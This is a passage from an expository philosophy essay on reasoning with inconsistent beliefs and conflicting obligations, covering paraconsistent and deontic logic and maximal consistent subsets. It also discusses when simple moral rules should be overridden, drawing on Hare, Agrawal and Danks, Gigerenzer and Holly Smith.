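4. Everyone ought to break their promises. (This follows from lines 2 and 3, since line 2 rules out the first half of line 3.)

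She could replace the statement about promises with any other, including its opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) defines a logic as explosive if A and not-A together imply every B, and as paraconsistent if they do not. Classical logic is explosive, and so are most of the standard alternatives to it.

People who find a contradiction in their views do not conclude that everything is true. David Hume admitted in 1740 that he knew neither how to correct his earlier opinions "nor how to render them consistent", but he did not draw that conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* cites a remark by the logicians Peter Schotch and Ray Jennings that it would not help to tell Hume that if all his opinions were true, every sentence would be true. We could tell him at most that some of his opinions were wrong, and he was anguished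 because he already knew that.

### Conflicting obligations

A similar problem arises in deontic logic, and it takes only two duties that clash. Suppose you have promised your brother that you will go to his wedding, and promised your mother that you won't. Let p stand for going, and O(p) for "you ought to go". Standard deontic logic includes agglomeration, which combines two duties into one, and the principle that you ought to do whatever follows logically from something you ought to do. Together they give this argument:

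1. O(p).
2. O(not-p).
3. O(p and not-p), by agglomeration.
4. O(q), for any q at all, because "p and not-p" implies q.

So you ought to burn down the church, and you also ought not to. Standard deontic logic also has an axiom, called "No Conflicts" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*, on which lines 1 and 2 cannot both be true. The axiom doesn't help someone who thinks that both promises bind her, because her view contradicts it and ordinary explosion follows. Dropping the axiom doesn't help either, since the four lines don't use it. Goble (2009) points out in *Normative Conflicts and The Logic of 'Ought'* that such conflicts seem commonplace, although the standard logic makes them impossible.

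Bernard Williams rejected agglomeration, so he would stop the argument at line 3. Goble's *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I* (2003) studies a logic without agglomeration, in which possible worlds are ranked by value. Roughly, you ought to do something if there is a world in which you do it, and you also do it in every world at least as good. Suppose you go to the wedding in one world and stay away in another, and neither world is at least as good as the other. Then you ought to go and you ought to stay away, but it doesn't follow that you ought to do both. If all worlds were comparable, one of these two would be at least as good as the other, and in that world you would both go and stay away, which is impossible. The standard logic assumes that all worlds are comparable, so it rules out such conflicts.

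Without agglomeration, however, people can't draw some inferences they need. In an example from the philosopher John Horty, Smith ought either to fight in the army or to do alternative service, and he ought not to fight. Clearly he ought to do alternative service, but to reach this conclusion he has to combine his two duties into one.

A natural compromise is to combine duties only when they are consistent with each other, as Smith's are. This blocks line 3, but conflicting duties still lead to explosion in another way. You ought to go to the wedding, so you ought to go to the wedding or burn down the church. That duty is consistent with your duty not to go, because you could satisfy both by staying away and burning down the church. So you may combine them, which implies that you ought to burn down the church.

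The trouble comes from weakening a duty to do one thing into a duty to do either that thing or another, and then combining the result with a duty that conflicted with the original. One remedy is to combine your original duties before drawing any consequences from them. Smith's argument still works, because he starts with both of his duties. Another remedy is to draw no consequences from a duty to do something that is also forbidden. That prevents both explosions, but you could no longer infer from your promise to go to the wedding that you ought to be in town that day.

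### Maximal consistent subsets

In 1970, Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed a general method for reasoning from inconsistent premises. The reasoner first groups her premises into maximal consistent subsets, which are consistent sets to which she cannot add another of her premises without contradiction. She then applies classical logic to each subset separately.

Suppose someone accepts the four drowning-child statements and also (e), that people ought to keep their promises. The first four cannot all be true, but any three of them can be true together with (e). So there are four maximal consistent subsets, each leaving out one of the first four statements.

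| Left out | Kept | What the subset implies about the two children |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | (b), (c), (d), (e) | Neither refusal is wrong |
| (b) | (a), (c), (d), (e) | Both refusals are wrong |
| (c) | (a), (b), (d), (e) | Only the nearby refusal is wrong, because distance matters |
| (d) | (a), (b), (c), (e) | Only the nearby refusal is wrong, and the cases differ in more than distance |

A cautious reasoner accepts only what follows from every subset. If she has promised to drive her neighbour to the airport, all four subsets imply that she ought to do it, so her confusion about famine relief does not affect the promise. Whether she must help the distant child remains open, since one subset implies that she must and the other three imply that she need not. More surprisingly, she can't yet rely on the principle that letting the nearby child drown is wrong, because it is missing from one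 subset.

It would be a mistake to accept whatever most of the subsets imply. Each of the statements (a) to (d) is in three of the four subsets, so someone who followed this rule would accept all four again, and the contradiction would remain.

A bolder reasoner accepts whatever follows from at least one consistent subset of her principles. She accepts that she must help the distant child and also that she need not. But no single subset supports both conclusions, so she can't combine them to derive anything about breaking promises. The bold rule is a poor guide to what is true, since it leads her to accept two claims that can't both be true, but it may be useful for listing the conclusions that have some support among her principles.

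For duties, the choice between the two rules corresponds to an old dispute about moral dilemmas. In 1973, Bas van Fraassen proposed that a person ought to do something if it is needed to satisfy some group of her duties that she can satisfy together, which is roughly the bold rule. On the Saturday when your neighbour needs a lift and your sister goes into labour, his rule implies that you ought to drive your neighbour and that you ought to drive your sister. The cautious rule implies only that you ought to drive one or the other. Someone who thinks she would owe an apology for breaking either promise will probably prefer van Fraassen's rule.

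Horty later showed that one can express van Fraassen's proposal in default logic, which computer scientists designed for rules of thumb that have exceptions. In such a logic, adding a premise can remove a conclusion, which never happens in classical logic. Suppose the woman with the five statements comes to believe that people may break their promises to prevent a death. If (e) has no exceptions, it contradicts this new belief and is missing from some of her subsets, so the conclusion that she must keep every promise no longer follows from all of them.

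The results also depend on how she divides up her principles. Suppose she learned (a) and (e) together, as the single principle that decent people rescue drowning children and keep their promises. Then the subset that leaves out the duty to rescue also leaves out the duty to keep promises, so her duty to keep promises no longer follows from every subset, even though her beliefs haven't changed. To lose as few conclusions as possible, she has to state her principles as separately as she can.

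### Ranking the principles

So far the method treats all statements as equally good candidates for removal, but most people would rather give up (d) than (a). Someone with a ranking can start with the statement she trusts most and work down the list, adding each one unless it contradicts those she has already added. If her order is (a), (e), (c), (d), (b), she leaves out only (b), so she agrees with Singer that she ought to give. If she moves (b) up to second place, she leaves out (d) instead and concludes that the cases differ in more than distance. Any three of the four statements that conflict are consistent, so she always leaves out whichever of the four she trusts least.

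A partial ranking can help too. If she is sure only that she trusts (a) more than the other three, she can ignore the subset that omits (a). The remaining three subsets all imply that letting the nearby child drown is wrong, so she can use that principle again, though the question of distant aid stays open.

The method depends on a ranking but does not supply one. If she is equally sure of all four, she has no reason to remove one before another. She might also give (b) a high rank because it saves her money.

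Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte propose a different approach for someone who has not yet found all her conflicts. Their logic gives the same results as standard deontic logic when her obligations are consistent, and combines inconsistent ones "as much as possible". The logic is adaptive, meaning that she may combine two duties on the assumption that neither is involved in a conflict. If she later finds that one is, she withdraws the steps that relied on the assumption. So she needn't check all her duties before she starts, but she can't be sure that a conclusion will last.

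### Logics that tolerate contradictions

Reasoning with maximal consistent subsets keeps classical logic but restricts which premises someone may use together. A paraconsistent logic lets her use them all, but changes which conclusions follow from them. *Paraconsistency Everywhere* (2002) gives several reasons for using such a logic. She might think that when an argument derives an arbitrary conclusion from a contradiction, the conclusion is irrelevant to the premises, that an inconsistent theory can be informative without committing anyone to every claim, or even that some contradictions are true.

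The philosopher Graham Priest holds this last view, known as dialetheism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, valid arguments cannot lead from truths to falsehoods, so if some contradictions are true but not every statement is, explosion must be invalid. The usual example is the sentence "This sentence is not true", which seems to be true if it isn't, and not true if it is. Priest also gives the example of a country whose constitution grants the vote to all property holders and denies it to all women, written by men who never imagined that a woman might own property. When a woman acquires some, Priest thinks that she both has and does not have the right to vote. One might reply that the constitution contradicts itself, but her legal position is unsettled until a court decides.

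In Priest's best-known system, a statement can be true, false, or both. An argument is valid if its conclusion is at least true (true or both) whenever all its premises are. Suppose that "declining is permissible" is both true and false, and "everyone ought to break their promises" is only false. Then the first three lines of the explosive argument are at least true, but line 4 is not. The argument fails at the step from lines 2 and 3 to line 4, which reasons by elimination: A or B, not A, therefore B.

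People constantly reason by elimination. Smith needs it to conclude that he ought to do alternative service, and a doctor needs it to rule out a diagnosis. Classical logicians also treat "if A, then B" as meaning "not-A or B", so without elimination one can no longer argue from A and "if A, then B" to B. Someone who gave up elimination would avoid the explosion, but she would also lose the argument from (a), (c) and (d) to the conclusion that she must help the distant child, which revealed her conflict. Priest responds by adding a stronger kind of "if" and allowing reasoning by elimination as a default wherever there is no reason to expect a contradiction.

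Newton da Costa and Walter Carnielli published a paraconsistent deontic logic in 1986. In systems like da Costa's, a person can mark a statement as well behaved, and classical logic then applies to it fully. She could mark her beliefs about promises as well behaved, leave her beliefs about distant aid unmarked, and reason by elimination only about promises. But she has to know where her conflicts are to mark her beliefs correctly, and if she marks a contradictory pair as well behaved, explosion returns. Accepting O(p) and O(not-p) can also leave her with a duty to do the impossible. If her logic keeps agglomeration, line 3 of the wedding argument still follows, and she must either reject "ought implies can" or accept another contradiction.

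In *A Paraconsistentist Approach to Chisholm's Paradox*, Coniglio and Peron develop several related logics. Contradictory obligations imply everything in some of these logics but not in others, and one system combines features of both kinds. They apply these logics to a puzzle that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. A man ought to go and help his neighbours, and it ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. In fact he doesn't go. In standard deontic logic, his duty to go implies that he ought to tell them, and his failure to go implies that he ought not to.

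Paraconsistent logics, which tolerate contradictory obligations, stop a contradiction from spreading, but the man in Chisholm's case may not need one. His principles don't conflict, since he could have followed them all by going to his neighbours and telling them he was coming. Many logicians conclude that standard deontic logic represents "if" badly in such cases, and a paraconsistent logic would not fix that.

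### Beliefs in compartments

People with inconsistent beliefs avoided explosion long before anyone designed a logic to prevent it. The philosopher David Lewis offered an explanation in "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), using a mistake of his own. He used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. As with the drowning-child statements, any two of these beliefs are consistent, but all three together are not. Lewis wrote that his beliefs had been in overlapping fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. No fragment contained all three beliefs, so he never reasoned from premises that implied everything.

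His reasoning from fragments was much like the bold rule for maximal consistent subsets, since he believed whatever some fragment implied but could not combine beliefs from different fragments. However, the fragments depended on which beliefs came to mind together, not on a calculation, so they need not have been as large as consistency would allow.

Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, argues that a limited agent needs divisions of this kind. A person can think about only a few beliefs at once, and on his account only these can affect what she does. The rest are in long-term memory, which is too large to search fully before she has to act. Beliefs recalled at random would hardly ever be relevant, so she must store them in groups by subject and search one or two groups at a time. She can then recall useful beliefs, but she is unlikely to notice contradictions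 between beliefs in different groups.

She will miss useful conclusions too. Cherniak describes a man, Smith, who knows that a flame can ignite petrol and that the match in his hand is burning. He holds the match over a petrol tank to see whether the tank is empty, because he needs light and thinks of the match only as a source of it. Experts make the same kind of mistake. For at least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in cultures of bacteria, and that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing there. They seem to have remembered the first fact as a laboratory nuisance and the second as theory, and did not consider that moulds might release something that kills bacteria.

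Cherniak thinks memory can be divided too much as well as too little. Someone whose beliefs were split into many small, isolated groups would miss so many connections that her beliefs could hardly be called a single view of the world. If they were split into a few large groups that she rarely considered together, she might seem more like several people. His argument establishes that some division is necessary, but he does not claim that the divisions in actual human memory are the best ones.

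Hoek objects in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* that theories of fragmented belief allow too much. If fragments are fully separate, a person could believe in one fragment that her coat is red and in another that it is not. We could then learn that she has a belief without learning anything about which beliefs she lacks, and we would struggle to predict what she will do. We could add a rule that no two fragments may contradict each other, but Hoek finds this arbitrary. It is also hard to see how a person would follow the rule if her fragments were fully separate.

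Hoek proposes instead that every belief answers a question, and that questions can have other questions as parts. "What month is it?" is part of "What is the date?", so anyone who believes that it is 13 March also believes that it is March. On his theory, a minimally rational person's answer to a large question always agrees with her answers to its parts. "How old are Jill and Jack?" and "How old are Jill and Jane?" both include the question of Jill's age, so her answers to them must give Jill the same age. Hoek calls conflicts over a shared part blatant and all other conflicts opaque. He holds that minimally rational people do not have blatant conflicts, but that anyone can have opaque ones.

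In one of his examples, Joe believes that he is free on Wednesday, that he has to go to Sarah's birthday party, and that her party is on Wednesday. The inconsistency is opaque because these beliefs answer separate questions. It becomes blatant once Joe combines the date of the party with each of the other two beliefs, because he then answers both yes and no to whether he must go to a party on Wednesday.

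The drowning-child statements fit this pattern. They answer separate questions about the nearby child, the distant child, the importance of distance, and the differences between the cases. If a person combines (c) and (d) with (a), she will think that the cases are morally alike and that refusing is wrong in both. If she combines them with (b) instead, she will think that refusing is wrong in neither, so she now has opposite answers to one question. On Hoek's account, she did not need to keep (a) and (b) sealed off from each other in her mind. She could hold both because she had never asked a question large enough to include both cases.

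Hoek's theory may expect too much of people. Some of the philosophers whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested rated two trolley cases equally bad and then accepted a principle that seems to imply that one is worse. Hoek could say that the conflict was still opaque because these philosophers had not asked whether the principle covers the two cases. That is possible, but they were experts who had read the cases a few minutes earlier. If their conflict counts as opaque, it is harder to say what a blatant one would look like outside simple examples.

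### Leaving a contradiction alone

In *Change in View* (1986), the American philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that explosion need not worry anyone who distinguishes logic from reasoning. A rule of logic describes which statements imply which others, but a person who accepts the premises should not always infer the conclusion. If she believes A and that A implies B, but has excellent evidence against B, she might do better to give up A. Even when the conclusion is true, she may have no use for it. Any belief A implies endless trivial statements of the form "A or B", and Harman thought that she should avoid cluttering her mind with them. So although the contradiction among the drowning-child statements implies that everyone ought to break their promises, it gives her no reason to believe this.

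Harman also denied that a person must always remove a contradiction as soon as she notices it. She may not know how, or may have more urgent things to do. It can then be reasonable to keep the conflicting beliefs for now and try to avoid inferences that exploit the contradiction. Many people respond this way to the paradox raised by the sentence "This sentence is not true". They can't say which of the assumptions behind the paradox is false, and they keep using the word "true" as before.

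It is less obvious which inferences exploit a contradiction. Nobody is likely to use all four lines of the explosive argument by accident. A more realistic danger is that someone like the woman with the famine appeal reasons from (a), (c) and (d) about a rich acquaintance and from (b) about herself. Neither argument contains a contradiction, but each depends on an answer to a question she has not settled. Maximal consistent subsets can make Harman's advice more precise. A conclusion that follows from every such subset does not depend on which of (a) to (d) she eventually gives up, but she should treat a conclusion that follows from only some of them as unsettled.

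Acting is harder than believing, because a person can't always wait until she has resolved the contradiction. In *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government*, the computer scientist Jon Doyle (1987) described agents whose beliefs and desires come from different sources and conflict. According to Doyle, until such an agent removes the conflict, its actions can be rational only relative to some part of its attitudes, so it has to choose which part to act on. This is compatible with Harman's view, since the agent can act on one part without rejecting the rest.

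### What the methods cost

Working with every maximal consistent subset can take far more effort than looking for a single contradiction. A person with ten separate conflicts, each like the drowning-child set, has only 40 conflicting statements, but they form 1,048,576 (4^10) maximal consistent subsets. Computer scientists have also shown that, in the worst case, deciding whether a conclusion follows from all of the subsets, or from at least one of them, is probably harder than checking consistency. These problems are at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which roughly means that they would remain hard even for a machine that could check any set of statements for consistency in a single step.

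Delgrande (2020) uses maximal subsets of moral rules to work out the best outcome an agent can attain in given circumstances. He places his method at the same level of computational complexity and calls this "not unreasonable". That may be fair for a computer with a short list of rules. But a person with too many values to check even for ordinary consistency, as Cherniak calculated, could not use the method on all of them at once.

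She can still use it on a small scale. The four subsets in the table take a few minutes to work out, and she can ignore her other nine conflicts if they are irrelevant to the question. A complete ranking saves even more work, because with 40 statements in order she needs to check at most 40 times whether the next one is consistent with those already added, and never has to list the million subsets. Each check could still be hard. In Priest's logic, testing whether an argument is valid is no harder in the worst case than in classical logic, so the main drawback for her is losing useful inferences. Following Harman's advice takes the least calculation but also gives her the least guidance about what to conclude.

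People compartmentalize their beliefs without deliberate effort, which is why a harmful compartment can last for years. Imagine a trustee who handles a foundation's grants on Mondays and its investments on Fridays. He funds a clinic that treats children with lead poisoning and buys shares in the smelter that is poisoning them. He has read both files but hasn't noticed the connection, and he would be horrified to learn of it. Cherniak mentions work by the psychologist William McGuire, who found that people's beliefs became more consistent when he asked them to state related ones close together. Asking the trustee about the clinic and the smelter together would probably help him too, but someone would first have to suspect that they were related.

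## Simple moral rules as guides, and when to override them

The trustee who funds a clinic on Mondays and buys shares in a smelter on Fridays probably follows simple rules, such as "pay for treatment that helps sick children" and "invest where the return is good". Each rule serves the foundation well in most weeks. Most people make most of their moral choices with similar rules, which they did not work out themselves and seldom examine. Philosophers disagree about whether such rules are part of what makes an act right or only a convenient way of choosing.

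### Standards and methods

Nineteenth-century critics of utilitarianism complained that nobody has time to work out how an act will affect the general happiness before doing it. John Stuart Mill answered them in *Utilitarianism* (1861) with a comparison that Dennett (1986) quotes at length in *The Moral First Aid Manual*. Navigation depends on astronomy, but sailors don't have time to calculate the positions of the sun, the moon and the main stars at sea, so they take the Nautical Almanac, a book of tables with these positions "ready calculated". Mill thought that people likewise go out into life with their minds made up on the common questions of right and wrong.

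His reply separates a standard of rightness from a decision method. A standard of rightness is an account of what makes an act right, whether or not anyone could use it when deciding. A decision method is the procedure a person follows to decide. Eugene Bales argued in 1971 that utilitarianism could be the correct standard even if it were hopeless as a method, so the complaint about time does not refute it. In 1984 Peter Railton added that someone who wants to bring about the best outcomes may do better by not always aiming at them. For example, a husband who calculated the benefits of every kindness to his wife might not be a good husband.

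Agrawal and Danks's *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents* starts from a distinction between two levels of moral thinking that the British philosopher R. M. Hare developed in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the critical level, a person works out which principles to live by, and at the intuitive level, she applies them to particular situations. Hare imagined an "archangel" with unlimited powers of thought, who could always think at the critical level, and a "prole" who is incapable of critical thinking and has to rely on intuition. Real people are somewhere in between and need both. Hare left it to psychologists to determine the proportions, and in 1981 he lacked the data and mathematics to do so himself.

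### Why good maxims collide

A maxim is a simple moral rule that gives good results in most cases and may be overridden in some. Two good maxims can easily conflict. Suppose that over ten years a woman makes 1,000 choices about whether to keep a promise and 200 about whether to help someone in urgent need. In ten of these choices, she can help only by breaking a promise.

In each of those ten cases, at least one of her maxims gives the wrong answer. If "keep your promises" is wrong in all ten and right everywhere else, it is still right 99% of the time. If instead "help people in urgent need" is wrong in all ten, it is still right 95% of the time. If she dropped either maxim to end the conflict, she would lose well over a hundred right answers to avoid at most ten wrong ones.

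Her rules are consistent as long as she treats them as maxims, because "keeping a promise is usually right" and "helping someone in urgent need is usually right" can both be true. They still conflict in practice ten times in ten years.

She shouldn't settle those ten cases by choosing the maxim with the better record. The 99% record of "Keep your promises" may come entirely from cases where nobody was in need, so she can't use it to judge cases where somebody is. She might have to think about the particular case, which takes time.

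### The value of stopping to think

Agrawal and Danks offer a way to decide when thinking is worth the time. They assume act consequentialism as the standard of rightness, though they do not endorse it and say that other standards could replace it. In their model, an agent with one maxim first decides whether to consider overriding it. If she does consider it, she then decides whether to override it.

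1. Following the maxim has a value of 0, which serves as the baseline.
2. Overriding it has a value of either +2N or -2N, and she thinks each equally likely.
3. If she deliberates for a certain time, she will find out which.
4. If she finds that overriding would do good, she overrides and gets 2N. If she finds that it would do harm, she follows the maxim and gets 0.

Before she deliberates, she therefore expects deliberation to be worth

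½ × 2N + ½ × 0 = N.

This is the value of computation, or how much she expects further thinking to improve her decision, not counting the time and effort it takes. She should deliberate only if N outweighs that time and effort.

A man has a rule of keeping secrets. One friend confides that he might sell his bicycle, and a neighbour is looking for one. If the man tells the neighbour, his friend may be pleased or annoyed. Another friend confides that she has stopped taking her heart medicine. If the man tells her sister, the sister may persuade her to start again, or the friend may stop confiding in anyone and get worse. In either case, he could find out which outcome is more likely by spending an hour asking careful questions and thinking, and that hour is worth 10 units to him.

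| | Bicycle | Heart medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the secret | 0 | 0 |
| Tell, if telling does good | +4 | +1,000 |
| Tell, if telling does harm | -4 | -1,000 |
| Value of computation (N) | 2 | 500 |
| Cost of thinking | 10 | 10 |
| Expected net gain from thinking | -8 | +490 |

He should keep quiet about the bicycle without further thought, but he should think hard about the medicine. The model does not imply that he should tell the sister. If he discovers that telling her would do harm, he keeps the secret, and the hour of thinking was still worthwhile.

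The equal chances in step 2 make the arithmetic easy, but they are odd for a maxim that is supposed to be right in most cases. If overriding does good with a probability p of one half or less, the value of computation is p × 2N. Suppose the man thinks there is only a 1% chance that telling the sister would help. Thinking is then worth 10 units, which only offsets the 10 units lost by thinking, although lives may be at stake. So to justify deliberation, he needs some reason to suspect that his maxim is wrong this time, as well as high stakes.

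A conflict between maxims gives her such a reason. "Keep your promises" was wrong in at most 1% of the woman's 1,000 choices, but when it conflicts with her duty to help, at least one of the two must be wrong. If she has no idea which, the chance that she should break her promise rises from 1% to about 50%, and thinking becomes about 50 times as valuable. If she discarded one of the maxims to make her rules consistent, she would lose this kind of warning.

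### Rule worship, collapse and regress

Rule consequentialists hold that an act is right if it follows from rules that would have the best results if everyone adopted them. Critics have long raised two objections to this view, and Agrawal and Danks claim their model avoids both.

An agent in the model overrides her maxim whenever thinking is worth the effort and shows that overriding would be better. She therefore never engages in "rule worship", which means obeying a rule even when you know that breaking it would do more good. Agrawal and Danks compare her to a chess player who normally tries to control the centre of the board but gives it up when she sees a forced checkmate in three moves.

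The reply works less well for an example that W. D. Ross published in 1930. Keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else. Ross thought it far from obvious that we should break it. But since the agent already knows the figures, the model implies that she should break her promise for the one extra unit. Agrawal and Danks could say that a real person would never know the exact totals and would not spend time on a possible gain of one unit. That explains why people should usually keep promises, but no decision method can answer someone who agrees with Ross, because their objection is to the standard of rightness.

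"Collapse" is the worry that a rule that gets every case right would need so many exceptions that following it would amount to judging each act separately. Hare mocked such rules with a 43-word principle about acts that are G, except when they are necessary to avoid acts that are F. In the model, the agent can keep her maxim short because she finds the exceptions by thinking instead of writing them into the rule in advance.

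How long she thinks can also vary with the stakes, N. Suppose a quick look takes effort worth 2 units and is right 75% of the time, while an hour's thought takes effort worth 10 units and is right 95% of the time. If she acts on what she finds, thinking with accuracy a is worth N × (2a - 1). When N is 2, a quick look is worth only 1, so she should follow the maxim. When N is 10, the quick look is worth 5, which is more than the effort it takes, but the hour is worth only 9, which is less. When N is 500, she should take the hour. At that point she is judging the act by its consequences, much as an act consequentialist would. This isn't a problem for Agrawal and Danks, because they offer maxims only as a method, and the objection that rules collapse into act consequentialism applies to people who offer rules as a rival standard of rightness.

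A harder problem is that estimating the value of thinking takes thought too. Before spending an hour on the heart medicine question, the man might spend five minutes deciding whether the hour is worthwhile, and he could ask the same about those five minutes. Agrawal and Danks answer that people approximate the calculation, using habits they may have learned or inherited. Experiments suggest that people are good at adjusting how much they think. In laboratory choices, for instance, they act as if they imagine a single outcome when little is at stake, and choose more carefully when the stakes rise. Studies of online chess also find that the time players take is related to how much thinking would help them.

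This reply stops the regress, because a habit needs no further calculation to trigger it, but it relies on the habit being good. Chess players can learn which positions deserve thought because they soon find out whether they won, whereas the man who kept quiet about the heart medicine may never learn what would have happened if he had told the sister. Agrawal and Danks admit they do not know whether people compute these decisions or use further rules of thumb, or where such rules would come from. Their evidence makes it plausible that people have a working sense of when to stop and think, but little of it is about moral choices.

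### Giving disasters extra weight

Some rules seem too strict when you picture how things usually turn out. Most toddlers who play alone beside a pond for ten minutes come to no harm, but few parents would allow it. Agrawal and Danks use Russian roulette to explain why giving disasters extra weight can be sound.

In Russian roulette, a revolver has six chambers and one bullet. Suppose playing brings a thrill worth 1 unit with a probability of 5/6, and death, worth minus a billion, with a probability of 1/6. The average result is a loss of about 167 million, so nobody should play. But suppose a person decides by imagining the game several times, with a 1/6 chance of picturing death each time. Death is so bad that she will refuse if she pictures it even once. If she imagines ten games, the chance that she never pictures death is (5/6)^10, or about 16%, so she refuses only 83.85% of the time.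 She would need to imagine 51 games to refuse 99.99% of the time.

In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu worked out a better way to imagine outcomes, in which each should come to mind in proportion to its probability multiplied by how good or bad it is. This product is less than 1 for the thrill and about 167 million for death, so death is almost certain to come to mind first. She would then refuse more than 99.99% of the time after imagining just one game. Agrawal and Danks print a slightly different formula from the same work, which measures how far each outcome is from the gamble's average. That formula would not give this result, because it makes each outcome of any two-outcome gamble come to mind half the time.

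The advantage is greater when disasters are rarer. Lieder and colleagues describe a motorcyclist without a helmet who has a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster worth minus a billion. If she imagined outcomes as often as they really occur, she would need to imagine almost 700,000 rides for an even chance of picturing the disaster. With the weighted method, she would picture it on a single imagined ride at least 99.85% of the time.

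A person who overweights outcomes in this way can still accept some risks. If the revolver had ten billion chambers, the product for death would be 0.1 and the product for the thrill about 1. Death would come to mind only about 9% of the time, so she would usually play, which would be the right choice given these values.

However, the weighted method helps only if she starts with roughly correct probabilities, and it can distort what people believe. Lieder and colleagues asked people how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015. The participants overestimated murders by a factor of 159 and underestimated how many people had moved home by about half. A parent can reasonably let the thought of a drowning keep her toddler away from the pond, but she should not judge how often children drown by how easily she imagines it.

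### Who calculated the almanac

We have assumed so far that people's maxims give good results in most cases, but Dennett doubts that anyone has shown this. He points out that astronomers calculated the Nautical Almanac, while utilitarians have never derived everyday moral rules from their theory. He compares moral philosophers to forecasters whose perfect program for predicting tomorrow's weather takes a month to run, so they make their daily forecasts by looking at the maps, consulting a few favourite sayings and voting. Moral philosophers are worse off, because they do not even agree on the program.

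Even with unlimited time, calculating consequences might have no natural end. In 1986, Dennett wrote that nobody could yet tell whether the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had been good or bad, since it might have prevented something worse. A chess program can judge moves by working backwards from checkmate, but life has no such endpoint. He also cites Onora O'Neill, who showed that two utilitarians, Garrett Hardin and Peter Singer, used the same information to reach opposite conclusions about feeding famine victims.

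This is a problem for step 3 of the model, in which enough thought reveals whether overriding the maxim would do good. If the man can never find out whether telling the sister would help, spending an hour thinking about it is no use to him. But Dennett's argument is weaker in everyday cases. The long-run effects of telling her are unknown, but if they are as likely to be good as bad, he can still act on what he knows about the next few months.

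Mill thought that generations of experience supported everyday rules, even without a formal derivation. People do learn from experience that lying destroys trust. But those with the power to pass on a society's experience may pass on what suited them. Huckleberry Finn's neighbours also had generations of experience to draw on, and they learned from it to return runaway slaves.

Gigerenzer (2010) argues in *Moral Satisficing* that a simple rule sometimes does better than the calculation it replaces. Mill, Hare, and Agrawal and Danks all treat simple rules as substitutes for a calculation that would do better if we could carry it out. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a method of calculating the best way to divide money among investments, but he divided his own retirement investments equally. In one study, equal division did better than Markowitz's method, even though the method used ten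 years of stock market data. With 50 investments, it would have needed about 500 years of data to beat equal division. The calculation depends on estimates, and errors in them can do more damage than the crudeness of the simple rule.

By analogy, someone who estimates the effects of every lie might do worse than someone who never lies. The analogy is only suggestive, because researchers compared the two investment methods using records of what each would have earned, and nobody has comparable records for lying.

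Gigerenzer also rejects the advice to approximate the ideal calculation as closely as we can. He cites the theory of the second best, published in 1956. According to this theory, if an ideal result requires several conditions and one of them cannot be met, meeting more of the others may make the result better, worse, or no different. A politician who learned to predict next year's effects precisely but still ignored later ones might choose worse policies than one who followed tradition. The theory does not imply that calculating more usually does harm, so it does not support calculating less.

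In Gigerenzer's account, the rules people actually follow are less like "don't lie" or "don't kill" than like social habits, such as imitating peers, obeying authority, dividing things equally, and doing nothing if there is a default. He calls following such habits moral satisficing, adapting Simon's term. In a survey, 69% of Danes said they would donate an organ after death, but only about 4% were registered as potential donors, because in Denmark people had to sign up. In Sweden the figures were 81% and about 86%. The difference between the countries seems to come less from citizens' values than from which choice was the default.

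Habits like these also conflict. In a partial replication of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, published in 2009, 70% of participants were willing to keep giving what they thought were increasingly strong electric shocks when an experimenter told them to. In another version, participants first saw someone who seemed to be a fellow participant refuse, so two simple rules, imitating a peer and obeying an authority, now conflicted. By the argument above, this conflict should have prompted them to think, but 63% still obeyed.

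Gigerenzer does not claim that they were right to. His theory describes how people behave and how to help them reach the goals they already have, and he says explicitly that it does not determine which goals people should have. He judges a rule by its success in the world, not by its consistency with other rules. But someone has to say what counts as success for a moral rule, so his account still needs a standard of rightness.

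### Must a usable code be the true one?

Some philosophers think that a moral theory nobody can use cannot be true, because the point of morality is to guide action. If they are right, we cannot separate standards from methods as Bales did. Holly Smith examines their view in her book *Making Morality Work* (2018). Graham (2019) explains and criticises the book in a review of the same title.

Smith identifies four reasons for demanding that a moral theory be usable. Usability might be part of the concept of morality. Fairness might require that everyone be able to live a morally successful life, not only the clever and well informed. A usable theory might also make society better off, or lead people to do more of the acts that the theory counts as right.

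Smith distinguishes being able to use a theory to decide what to do from being able to do what the theory requires. Suppose a donor accepts the principle "do what saves the most lives" and firmly believes that a certain fund saves the most. She can draw a conclusion from her principle and act on it. But if her belief is false, she will not do what the principle requires. According to Smith, no plausible theory could protect people from every such mistake, so we should not reject a theory because some people apply it wrongly. The fault is in their information, and a good excuse can clear them of blame. This also answers the worry about fairness, because everyone can avoid blame, including people who cannot always act rightly.

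Smith treats uncertainty differently. A donor who is only 60% sure that the fund saves the most lives has no firm belief from which to draw a conclusion. Smith therefore adds a ranked list of decision guides to the standard of rightness, and the donor should use the highest one she can apply. The standard itself is at the top, followed by a guide that uses probabilities to weigh how right or wrong each act might be. The guides further down are easier to use, and the last permits any act. Smith concludes that a complete morality should include something everyone can use, although the true code itself need not be usable by everyone.

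A person may also be unsure how to rank the guides. Smith therefore adds a list of rules for ranking guides, then a list for ranking those rules, and so on without end. The person is supposed to stop at the first level where she is no longer uncertain. Graham suspects that people become more uncertain as the questions become more abstract, in which case many would never reach such a level. Agrawal and Danks stop their regress with a habit, which needs no firm belief about anything abstract. Smith cannot easily use this solution, because she wants everyone to have a guide they can knowingly apply.

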